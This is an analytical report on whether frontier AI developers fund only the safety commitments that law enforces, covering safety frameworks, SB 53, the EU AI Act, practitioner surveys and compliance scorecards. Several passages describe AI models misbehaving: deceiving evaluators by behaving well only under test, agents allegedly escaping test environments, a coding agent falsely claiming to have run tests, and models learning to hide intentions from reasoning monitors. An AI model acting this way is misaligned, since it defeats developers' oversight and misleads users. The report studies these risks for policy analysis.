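# Which AI safety commitments survive when companies fund only what the law enforces

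## What is a safety commitment, and what makes one enforceable?

A safety commitment is a company's public promise to take or avoid some action in order to reduce the risks of its AI. The commitments that bear most on catastrophic risk come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a few others. Some of these commitments are backed by law, but many are not. Many people suspect that this difference decides which commitments get staff and money.

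Suppose a developer has a duty to protect its users' personal data, and has also promised to keep its AI under human control. If it mishandles the data, European regulators can fine it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, may take action against an AI company that breaks a privacy commitment, even one that appeared only in promotional material, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Need a reminder about AI privacy compliance*. If the developer neglects its promise about human control, quite possibly nothing happens, at least until something goes badly wrong. Yet both jobs draw on the same engineers, computing power and few weeks before a release, so the developer has to decide how much of each to give the control work.

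### From principles to laws

Large technology companies began to publish ethics principles in the late 2010s. These were short statements that their AI would have qualities such as fairness, accountability and social benefit, and they usually didn't commit the company to any specific action. Pledges to governments came next, chiefly at the White House in July 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The first safety framework, a published document in which a developer explains how it will test for catastrophic risk and act on the results, appeared in September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and introduced the idea, counted twelve companies with such a document in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Legal duties took effect last, in the European Union from August 2025 and in California from January 2026.

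The newer kinds of commitment grew out of the older ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that companies pledged at Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and that both the European and the Californian rules now refer to those frameworks. So if a company wrote a safety document voluntarily in 2023, a prosecutor may be able to use its successor in court.

A safety commitment differs from a plan, such as "We plan to expand our safety team," which a company can change without breaking its word. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks what AI companies do about safety, urged them to announce good plans but keep these distinct from binding commitments. It also recommended two kinds of conditional commitment. In the first, a company commits to a safeguard if a particular warning sign appears, so that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on the response.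 In the second, which suits measures that are costly and do little good unless everyone adopts them, a company commits to a measure on condition that its rivals do the same, and says how they could assure it of that.

### How a safety framework works

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes safety frameworks as documents in which developers commit in advance to safety measures that apply once a model crosses a specified threshold. The paper compares this approach to a fire-resistant building code, which stops fires from starting, rather than to a fire escape.

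Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, which METR quotes, gives a fairly simple example. It starts from a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers the framework's safeguards once a model reaches it. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the help must go beyond what that person could have got from the tools of 2021.

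OpenAI then tests the model. The test has to draw out the model's full ability, because a model that does badly in a careless test may do much better for somebody who works at it. If the model reaches the threshold, OpenAI has committed to having security controls while it develops the model, and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A safeguard might be a filter that blocks questions about growing a pathogen. OpenAI has to hold the model back until the safeguards are good enough. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers abilities such as helping an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent. At that threshold, the safeguards have to be in place during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model.

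A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or withhold release if safeguards fall short of what a threshold requires. In December 2025, METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development.

OpenAI chose the threshold, runs the test, and decides what "sufficiently" means, so nearly every step leaves something to its judgement. A commitment is auditable if an outsider with the right access could decide whether the company had kept it. "We will run these tests on every new model before release" easily meets that standard. "We will sufficiently minimize the risk" meets it only if the company also states what result, or whose verdict, would show that it had kept the promise.

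### How a promise becomes enforceable

A promise that can be audited may still be unenforceable. To be enforceable, it needs a legal anchor, meaning a statute, regulation, contract or court-enforceable undertaking that gives someone outside the company the power to make it keep the promise. When six companies signed a new set of safety commitments at the White House in September 2026, President Trump described the agreement as "morally binding", but, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, nobody announced a mechanism to enforce it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues more generally that AI companies have no forum before which they must justify their safety decisions, and that they revise their commitments on their own.

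A statute is the most direct remedy. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually known as SB 53, requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and "comply with" it. Only the state's Attorney General can sue if the developer fails to comply, for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This only partly answers the complaint about the missing forum, because the developer still writes the framework and can change it, provided that it publishes any material modification within 30 days along with a justification. The Attorney General can therefore enforce the framework as it stands, but has no evident power under the Act to stop the developer from weakening it later.

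A developer could promise in a contract with a customer, an investor or an outside evaluator that it will run certain tests or open its systems to inspection, and the other party could sue if it broke that promise. Clear examples of such contracts for catastrophic risk are hard to find. The nearest may be the access that Anthropic gave to METR in October 2026, which the technology adviser and former lawyer Mark Neely (2026) described in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*. METR's staff use Anthropic's hardware, offices and internal tools, and METR publishes its own risk assessments, which Anthropic cannot veto. Anthropic can require redactions only in categories fixed beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Neely does not discuss whether a court could enforce any of this. Even if a court can enforce a contract, the parties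 can usually agree to change it, and the public is rarely a party.

A company can also give an undertaking to a regulator. The European Commission's *Article 93* page sets out how this works under the EU's AI Act. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before it does so, its AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company then offers to take measures against a Europe-wide risk, the Commission may make the offer binding by formal decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The regulator can then enforce the promise. Of the ways to make a promise binding, this one seems the best suited to vague safety goals, because the regulator can refuse an offer that is too loose to check. But it depends on a regulator that is willing to open the dialogue.

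The law on misleading statements has the widest reach, because it can apply to almost anything a company tells the public. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) notes that the 2023 White House pledges contained no enforcement terms. But by making the pledges publicly, the companies exposed themselves to the FTC's general power to act against unfair and deceptive practices. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* argues this point at more length. The FTC has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary schemes, including two schemes that governed transfers of European personal data to the United States. It judges a statement by the overall impression it gives a reasonable consumer, so vague wording is not a complete defence. US states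 have nearly identical powers.

This theory has limits, some of which Kelley Drye concedes. Many of the 2023 pledges were vague or concerned future action, and the firm identified only some as immediately actionable, such as the promise to test models internally and externally. Most of the FTC's privacy cases also ended in settlements, so courts have had few chances to decide how far the theory extends. And the law punishes a mismatch between what a company says and what it does, which the company can fix by changing either one. A developer that openly withdraws a promise has much less to be misleading about from then on.

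State prosecutors are now trying to apply the same law to chatbots. In October 2026, at least eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws (AsiaOne, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, 2026). Neely reads these suits as being about what the company said, not whether the model is dangerous. That reading is a little too simple, since the states also allege that ChatGPT harms children, but he is right that a safety claim in an advertisement can become evidence.

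Securities law also protects investors by forbidding a company that sells shares to the public from misleading buyers about anything material. According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit by four advocacy groups against five AI developers, Anthropic told prospective shareholders in November 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the whole insurance industry could underwrite. Such warnings protect the company that gives them, so securities law gives a developer a strong reason to describe the danger candidly but less reason to promise to do anything about it.

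### Duties to tell and duties to act

Among legal duties, the distinction between transparency duties and substantive duties matters a lot. A transparency duty requires a company to publish or report something. SB 53 contains several, such as the duty to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the state's approach as starting with "structured transparency" to build the evidence for later regulation. A substantive duty requires a company to achieve or refrain from something, regardless of what it has chosen to promise. For example, Article 55 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires developers of the most powerful models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks".

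A developer that does very little about a risk, and reports this truthfully and on time, meets a transparency duty but breaches a substantive one. California's rule that a developer must comply with its own framework falls between the two, because the state can punish a developer for violating the framework, but the developer decides what the framework requires.

Either sort of duty can produce symbolic compliance, in which a company adopts the offices, documents and procedures a law suggests but doesn't change the practice the law was meant to change. For example, a company can appoint a head of AI risk, give that person a committee and a template, and keep releasing models as before.

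### Deception, loss of control and power concentration

In this report, "deception" means an AI model misleading its developers or users about its actions, abilities or aims. A model is deceptive if it behaves well when it detects a test and otherwise pursues something else, but not if it merely gets a fact wrong. Lawyers also use the word for what companies do to consumers, which we call making misleading statements.

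Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both AI systems actively undermining the controls on them and people passively handing control over. Definitions differ on how severe the situation must be. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a strict definition from this year's International AI Safety Report, which requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs use the term much more broadly. They apply it to a July 2026 incident in which, they say, hundreds of AI agents escaped their test environments at OpenAI and broke into another company's platform, and OpenAI took days to notice. If OpenAI could then easily switch the agents off,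 the strict definition would exclude the incident. Anyone holding a company to a promise about "loss of control" needs to know which definition the company meant.

Power concentration is the use of advanced AI by a person, company or government to gain power that others can no longer check. For example, an official who wanted to ignore a court order would normally need the help of many people, some of whom would refuse. AI systems that did their work might not refuse. This can happen without any malfunction, since the model may be doing exactly what its operator asks. A model that obeys its operator perfectly therefore lowers the risk of loss of control but may raise the risk of power concentration.

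### What it means for a commitment to survive

When people say that a company has kept or dropped a safety commitment, they may be talking about its text, the practice it describes or the funding for that practice, and one of these can change without the others.

The text survives if the company still publishes the promise in a form that binds it as before. Companies edit these documents often, and many edits are harmless. Material changes are those that alter how a commitment binds, for instance its scope, threshold, strength or consequence. Replacing "we will" with "we aim to" is a material change, even though it affects only a few words. The practice survives if people at the company still do what was promised. A developer could keep its sentence about testing every model but cut the tests from six weeks to four days, or it could delete the sentence on legal advice and go on testing just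 as carefully. Funding survives if the work keeps its staff, computing power and time. In a fast-growing company, the answer can depend on whether one measures the amount of funding or its share of the total. If a safety team stays at fifty people while the company triples in size, its budget may be unchanged, but its share of the staff falls by two-thirds.

Anyone can compare two versions of a safety framework, but it is harder for outsiders to tell whether a company follows it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) observes that this often remains unclear. Funding is the hardest to check, because developers rarely publish how many people or how much computing power they assign to a particular promise.

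## Do companies fund only the principles that the law enforces?

Because there are so few published figures, researchers have mostly had to ask the people who do the work. Their answers support the view that a legal duty is one of the more dependable ways to get staff and money for a principle inside a company, but not that companies fund only what the law enforces. Nearly all of these people worked somewhere other than a frontier developer, so applying their answers to deception, loss of control or power concentration takes some care.

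### What the people doing the work report

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of "responsible AI", the industry's usual name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and similar principles. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations backwards and forwards until they found nothing new. They kept peer-reviewed studies, published up to August 2025, in which researchers dealt directly with people who build AI in companies. Most of the studies (106) used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Surveys appear in 28 and workshops in 26, but only two studies ran a controlled experiment.

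More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies gave responsible AI work a lower priority than the rest of AI development. The details are fairly similar across studies. Managers hired for product teams first. People who wanted to test a system for bias had to work within the product team's schedule, which sometimes left time for only a superficial check. Leaders resisted the work when it might cost money or delay a launch. Startups were generally worse than large companies because they had to worry about surviving.

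The figure of 120 shows how common the complaint is but doesn't measure the size of the shortfall. Many interviewees worked on responsible AI themselves, and people in almost any supporting role will say they need more colleagues. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published papers that qualified for the review, so they aren't outsiders either. Even so, the same complaint appears from 2019 to 2025 and at companies of very different sizes, so it probably reflects more than routine complaining.

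Stanford HAI's *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023) draws on interviews with 25 AI ethics practitioners, whose accounts help explain the pattern. Technology companies reward people for hitting numerical targets, and ethics is hard to quantify. The practitioners also had little formal authority, so they relied on personal relationships with engineers and product managers, which they often lost when the company reorganised its teams. A promise to keep people in control of AI is also hard to quantify. Everybody can see whether a launch date has slipped, but there is no simple measure yet of whether a model remains controllable.

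### Does privacy come first?

Privacy is a natural test of whether companies fund only what the law enforces, because those that handle personal data face strong privacy laws. Deng and colleagues report that privacy came first in all four surveys they found in which practitioners compared principles, and they connect this with privacy regulation. In two of the surveys, fairness and transparency ranked below reliability, safety, accountability and accessibility, but in the other two they were among the higher priorities.

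Two of the four surveys don't really support the premise. Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics*, surveyed 99 practitioners and lawmakers in 20 countries. Transparency came first, with the support of 77.8% of respondents, followed by accountability with 71.7% and privacy with 69.7%. Privacy did slightly worse among practitioners alone, with 43 votes, against 52 for transparency, 45 for sustainability, 44 for safety and 39 for fairness. Privacy didn't come first in either ranking, although gaps of one or two votes mean very little.

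Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, put similar questions to 175 AI practitioners and to two larger groups, one of which matched the US population. Each respondent picked the five most important of twelve values. Practitioners picked fairness more often than the general public did, and safety less often. When they judged particular systems, such as one that predicts disease, they also rated privacy as less important than the public did. But when respondents had to choose between privacy and fairness, or between privacy and the system's performance, most chose privacy. Deng and colleagues may have had this result in mind, though it doesn't show that respondents ranked privacy above everything else.

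A more basic problem is that these surveys asked people what they value, and an engineer can put fairness first while working for a company that has no budget for it. Khan and colleagues came a little closer by also asking what stands in the way of ethical AI. Of their respondents, 69.7% agreed that the absence of legal frameworks was an obstacle, and 68.7% said the same about the lack of monitoring bodies. But lack of ethical knowledge ranked higher, at 81.8%, and "business interest" came last of the fifteen obstacles. Since 29% of the respondents were legal practitioners, it isn't very surprising that many saw the absence of legal frameworks as an obstacle.

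### How a privacy law reaches engineers

*From Regulation to Engineering* (Ayalon, Toch and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of a law more directly. It surveyed 156 developers in the United States about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The survey ran from March to June 2020, about two years after the GDPR took effect. Developers rated, on five-point scales, how much the GDPR mattered, how seriously their employer took privacy (its "privacy climate"), their own attitudes to privacy, and how often they used practices such as restricting access to personal data.

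The researchers then estimated how strongly each of these was associated with the others. Developers who saw the GDPR as more important used more privacy practices, with a standardised coefficient of 0.695. A developer who was one standard deviation higher on the first scale was therefore about 0.7 standard deviations higher on the second, other things being equal. The two were also linked indirectly. Developers who thought the GDPR important tended to report a stronger privacy climate (0.456), a stronger climate went with more favourable personal attitudes (0.414), and those attitudes went with more privacy practices (0.353). Multiplying these three coefficients gives an indirect link of 0.067, roughly a tenth of the direct one.

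This suggests that a law can change what engineers build, but the study has several weaknesses as evidence. The developers reported on themselves at a single point in time, so the study can't establish what caused what. The scale for the GDPR's importance also included statements such as "Since the GDPR, we are collecting less personal information." A developer who agrees with that is already reporting a change in practice, so part of the correlation may come from asking nearly the same thing twice.

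About 60% of the developers worked for organisations that operated only in North America, and mostly had no legal duty to follow the GDPR. Yet developers' privacy practices did not differ significantly by where their organisations operated. This result bears most on enforcement, though Ayalon and colleagues mention it only in passing. They think the law influenced these developers through their organisations and markets. If so, the developers responded to the importance that others attached to the law rather than to its power to fine their employer.

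Even where privacy law applies, software may not comply with it. Ayalon and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which Horstmann and colleagues gave 30 professional developers explicit privacy prompts and access to an expert. Most of the code they wrote still violated the GDPR. Ayalon and colleagues also cite a survey by Prybylo and colleagues of 362 software team members in 23 countries, which found that a company's culture shaped its privacy practices more than the region's regulation did. In Ayalon and colleagues' own sample, 43% of developers said they at least occasionally collected as much personal data as possible in case they needed it later, a practice the GDPR more or less prohibits.

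### What else brings in resources

Deng and colleagues describe regulation as a powerful way to get companies to invest. Staff tell managers that without the work they want funded, the company may be unable to sell its product in a regulated market. This argument works best in companies where managers already listen to a legal department. The prospect of a law has also led companies to write internal policies, create specialist roles and set aside money before anyone could enforce it, as happened with the AI Act.

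Strictly speaking, this contradicts the claim that companies fund only what the law enforces, since a bill that may pass in two years isn't yet enforced. It is more plausible that they fund what they *expect* the law to enforce, but that still leaves out a good deal.

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies, or had done so within the previous three years. These people had no authority over products and had to persuade the teams that did. They succeeded by appealing to regulation or to product quality, arguing in the second case that a system that treats some users badly is defective. The researchers call the result a "minimum viable ethics", because product teams tend not to act on concerns that fit neither argument. Interviewees found harms that were still speculative especially hard to explain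 to product teams, a difficulty that also faces people who work on loss of control.

Customers can have a similar effect. Deng and colleagues cite two studies in which work on explaining a model's decisions gained support once customers visibly asked for it. Arguments about reputation and long-term profit also help, but several studies describe companies that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for publicity and did little about the underlying harm. Another way to win support is to make the work easier. Before 2022, few practitioners knew about the free software toolkits for measuring bias. Since 2023, studies have found many teams using them and adapting them to their own systems, and practitioners praise them because teams don't have to build everything from scratch.

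Outside investors can also discourage rigour. Winecoff and Watkins (2022), in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 young AI companies. Many of them cared about scientific rigour and checked their systems carefully, but two said that investors had dismissed this as a "science project" or a "high school project". They learned to describe their technology in terms investors liked and not to mention the rigour. Funders could easily dismiss a safety measure they find dull in the same way.

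Fairness testing doesn't fit neatly with the idea that companies fund only what the law enforces. Companies that use AI in lending or hiring already face laws against discrimination, so we would expect them to fund fairness testing well. Deng and colleagues found only a few studies of such fields, which covered finance, human resources and healthcare. In these studies, companies often listed fairness testing as a formal requirement but rarely gave it systematic support or assigned people who knew how to do it, so it stayed improvised. Then, from about 2023, studies of AI companies more generally began to report established testing procedures and specialist staff. The AI Act was on its way by then and may have contributed, but better tools and support from employers seem to have mattered at least as much.

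A legal ban on discrimination may fail to bring resources with it because it forbids an outcome without naming the test that a company should run. A rejected applicant can't see the model's error rates and may not know that a model was involved. A company can then satisfy most people who ask by pointing to a written policy.

### Symbolic compliance

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, showed how this happened in American employment. Civil rights law banned discrimination but largely left employers to work out how to comply. Employers built human resources departments with policies, training and complaint procedures. Courts found these structures much easier to assess than the thousands of decisions behind them, and came to treat them as evidence that an employer had taken due care. An employer could then get much of the legal protection by having the structure, whether or not it changed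 who got hired and promoted. Deng and colleagues cite Edelman's book *Working Law* and warn that the same may already be happening with responsible AI.

Ari Waldman, a law professor, found something similar in privacy. According to Ahlawat and colleagues' summary of his argument, technology companies hired privacy staff but limited their contact with product teams. The staff produced extensive documentation, and companies focused on following procedures rather than on achieving particular results. In Waldman's view, these constraints led the staff to serve the data collection they had hoped to restrain. Other researchers are less pessimistic, and both accounts could be true, even of the same company. Ahlawat and colleagues also mention evidence that privacy officers created new norms at their companies by setting up internal audits and dedicated engineering teams.

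If Edelman and Waldman are right, someone could conclude from the size of a company's privacy staff that the law had worked, even though inspecting the product might suggest otherwise. Documentation can mislead in the same way. Deng and colleagues report that some practitioners now have documentation among their performance targets, which has led to more of it. They also report a worry among practitioners that it will become a compliance exercise.

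Symbolic compliance was easy in employment because the duty was vague, a visible procedure could stand in for the result, and outsiders couldn't easily check the result. All three conditions also apply to frontier AI. A regulator can easily check that a developer has published a safety framework, but checking whether the developer's tests drew out a model's full ability takes access, expertise and computing power. Deng and colleagues suggest that regulators should require companies to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about each risk they identified, instead of asking them to fill in templates. That would probably help, although a determined company can write a plausible justification for almost anything.

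### What frontier developers disclose

Deng and colleagues call for more research on OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Most of the 161 studies they reviewed concern older predictive systems, such as models that score loan applications, and they say it's unclear whether the findings apply to frontier developers. They may not, because many employees joined these companies out of worry about catastrophic risk and the chief executives discuss it in public, neither of which was ever true of bias in credit scoring. But these companies also compete unusually hard to release the next model.

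The best recent attempt to get figures is a survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Five companies answered: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai. The survey asked each company to list its technical safety teams and give the approximate number of full-time staff, counting each person once.

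Only Z.ai said how many people were on a team, reporting "10+" who handle immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). OpenAI listed eight areas of work, including interpretability and "anti-scheming", and named two people who lead them. Anthropic and Meta also named teams but didn't give their sizes.

The answers on testing are a little more informative. Two companies said that the longest continuous access an outside evaluator had before a release was "more than two weeks", from a list of options that went up to "more than five weeks". OpenAI said that outsiders finished their tests only after it had deployed the model widely among its own staff. It also said that it had skipped one of the more laborious tests for GPT-5.5, in which a developer trains a copy of the model to excel at a dangerous task to see how capable it could become.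 OpenAI argued that this was unnecessary for a model whose weights it keeps private, and it had run such tests on a model that it released openly. That argument is reasonable, but it means that the amount of testing depends heavily on the company's own view of the threat.

Money is harder still to trace. OpenAI gives outside evaluators free use of its models, and Google DeepMind pays them, but neither gave a figure. The largest sums in the survey come from the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit side. It has initially committed $25 billion to curing disease and "AI resilience", and in March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within a year. These figures don't show how much will go to AI safety, let alone how much OpenAI spends on making its own models safe.

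One item in OpenAI's answers fits quite well with the premise that companies fund only what the law enforces. The company has added simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm to its standard pre-launch tests, and has set aside $2 million for outside research on AI and mental health. The Future of Life Institute notes that families were filing a growing number of wrongful-death suits over chatbots during roughly the same period. The risk of being sued may well have prompted both measures, but bad publicity and ordinary concern for users would have pushed the company in the same direction.

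### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI made the most specific promise of resources that any frontier developer has made. *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

The team lasted less than one year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Jeremy Kahn then reported in Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. In October 2024, OpenAI also closed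 a team that advised on how ready the company and the world were for more powerful AI.

The pledge was hard to audit, though its number makes it look more auditable than most safety commitments. The 20% referred to the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which was a fixed amount rather than a lasting share. If a company's computing power triples every year, 20% of the original stock is less than 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two. OpenAI also didn't say how it would spread the amount over the four years, so it could have supplied almost nothing in the first year and still claimed to be on course. Only OpenAI could see how it allocated its computers, so the public learned of the shortfall from people who had left or were willing to talk to a reporter.

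This case fits the view that a promise without legal force gets no money, but doesn't prove it. The work served no immediate product, no outsider could make OpenAI pay for it, and it lost the competition for computers. But OpenAI was also in a leadership struggle, in which Sutskever had voted to remove the chief executive, so the team might have lost support anyway. Research on alignment, the attempt to make models pursue the aims their developers intend, also continued after the team closed. The eight areas in OpenAI's 2026 survey answer overlap a good deal with what the team had set out to do. Without figures for staff or computing power, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has distributed the work across the company or reduced it.

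### Safety research that no law requires

Alignment research is the strongest evidence that companies fund more than the law enforces. Anthropic was already publishing research on interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network, in 2021. The EU AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. Companies' anticipation of these duties can't easily explain the earlier research, because the first draft of the Act, also from 2021, had no rules for such models. The work was funded for years without a law that required it or a clear prospect of one.

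Commercial usefulness explains more of it, because some alignment research has turned out to make better products. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Alignment researchers helped to develop it, and it became one of the main reasons chatbots were pleasant enough to sell. The "quality" argument that worked for Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees probably works here too. A coding agent that claims to have run tests it never ran is deceptive in the sense used here, and customers won't want to pay for it.

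A developer can also be its own customer. In its survey answers, OpenAI described a system that monitors the coding agents its staff use. One of OpenAI's most capable models, running at maximum reasoning effort, reviews each agent's full conversation and raises an alert if the agent seems to be acting against its user's intentions. That must use a fair amount of computing power. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires such a monitor, but a company whose agents write much of its code has an obvious interest in knowing whether they sabotage it.

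This explanation may also fit a later change in the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that the team would shift from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Complete explanations had proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text was going better. Tools that do this were becoming the basis of monitors on Anthropic's live systems, though they weren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

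A cynic could say that the company had lost patience with basic science and wanted something it could use. There are at least two kinder explanations. The team may have followed the results, as researchers usually should, or it may believe that very powerful AI is so close that research that takes five years to produce results could come too late to matter. The announcement would be the same in all three cases. It also describes a change in what the team works on, which doesn't by itself show whether the team will get more money or less.

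Some choices are hard to explain by either law or sales. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of deception. If a developer trains a model to avoid suspicious-looking reasoning, the model may learn to hide its intentions instead of changing them. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that developers should be cautious about such training, and reported that it had found and fixed cases where it accidentally graded the reasoning of some released models, a mistake few customers would have noticed. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, out of concern about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The people who run these companies, and the researchers they hope to recruit, seem to care about some of these risks regardless of law or sales.

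So commercial usefulness probably explains the funding of technical safety research better than law does, at least up to 2025, and conviction explains some of the rest. This judgement is based on timing and a handful of cases. A proper test would compare the staff and computing power each developer gave to a particular safety task before its legal duties began with what it gives now. The survey answers provide nowhere near that much detail.

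If the judgement is right, commercial incentives affect the three goals differently. Companies will pay to prevent deception that users notice, but they have less reason to pay for catching a model that misleads only its developers during a test. Developers have some reason to keep control of their systems, but not enough, because they would bear only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe. Commercial incentives may work against preventing the concentration of power, since a government or company that wants unchecked power could be a very valuable customer.

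## How many voluntary promises did companies keep?

Developers reveal little about their safety budgets, but they publish a good deal about what they do, which researchers have compared with what they promised. There is public evidence that companies did about half of what they promised the White House in 2023. Of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments, 12 have published the safety framework they promised. Neither figure shows exactly how many promises companies kept, because some keep a promise without telling anyone and others publish a document that does little of what they said it would.

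### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They made eight commitments:

- red-team their models, which means attacking them to find their weaknesses
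- share information about risks with other companies and governments
- protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark audio and images made by AI
- publish reports on what their models can and can't do
- research the risks to society
- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer

The White House text didn't say what would count as keeping any of these commitments, so the researchers turned them into 30 yes-or-no questions, or indicators, each tied to a phrase in the text. For example, under the seventh commitment, on research into risks to society, companies promised "empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children". Each of those four phrases became a question. "Empowering" is vague, so the researchers also wrote a test for it. The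 company had to identify its trust and safety team publicly, and its documents had to show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

Two researchers answered every question for every company, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. Two people answering at random would agree about half the time, so the questions were still quite open to interpretation even after the researchers had tightened the wording.

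The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of them scored nothing. (That average counts Palantir as a zero. The paper's own tables give Palantir full marks, which would raise the average to 23%.)

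A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a promise, not that the company broke it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company may guard its weights well and have good reasons not to explain how. Adobe says that it red-teams its image generator, but it scored zero for internal red-teaming because it doesn't make clear which risks it tests for. Several signatories mostly don't develop models, so they have few weights to protect. The July 2023 text also covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company that never built one could argue that the commitments didn't apply to it.

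A positive score can mislead too. Anthropic got full marks for watermarking because its models don't produce audio or images. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a company's constructive steps even when its other actions undermined those steps. The scores are therefore probably too low for security and too high for the vaguest promises.

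Companies' own accounts don't establish whether they kept their promises. Wang and colleagues note that Salesforce cited its bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, without saying whether the programme covers its AI systems. Anthropic did better, with a web page that lists each of its commitments beside what it has done about it. The page gives outsiders specific claims to check, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic kept its commitments.

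### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul promise was easier to check because it required companies to publish a document by a deadline. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France. They would set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they would stay below them, and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy a model at all. They also promised to assign "sufficient resources" to these commitments. Four more companies signed later.

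Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed. The deadline was 10 February 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Nine days later, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) announced that most of the original 16 companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had fallen short on at least one part of the promise.

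By March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 companies with a framework. The nine new ones were Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. xAI had only a draft. The later version cited by the Future of Life Institute dates from August 2025, six months after the deadline. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither as a framework for severe risks. Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

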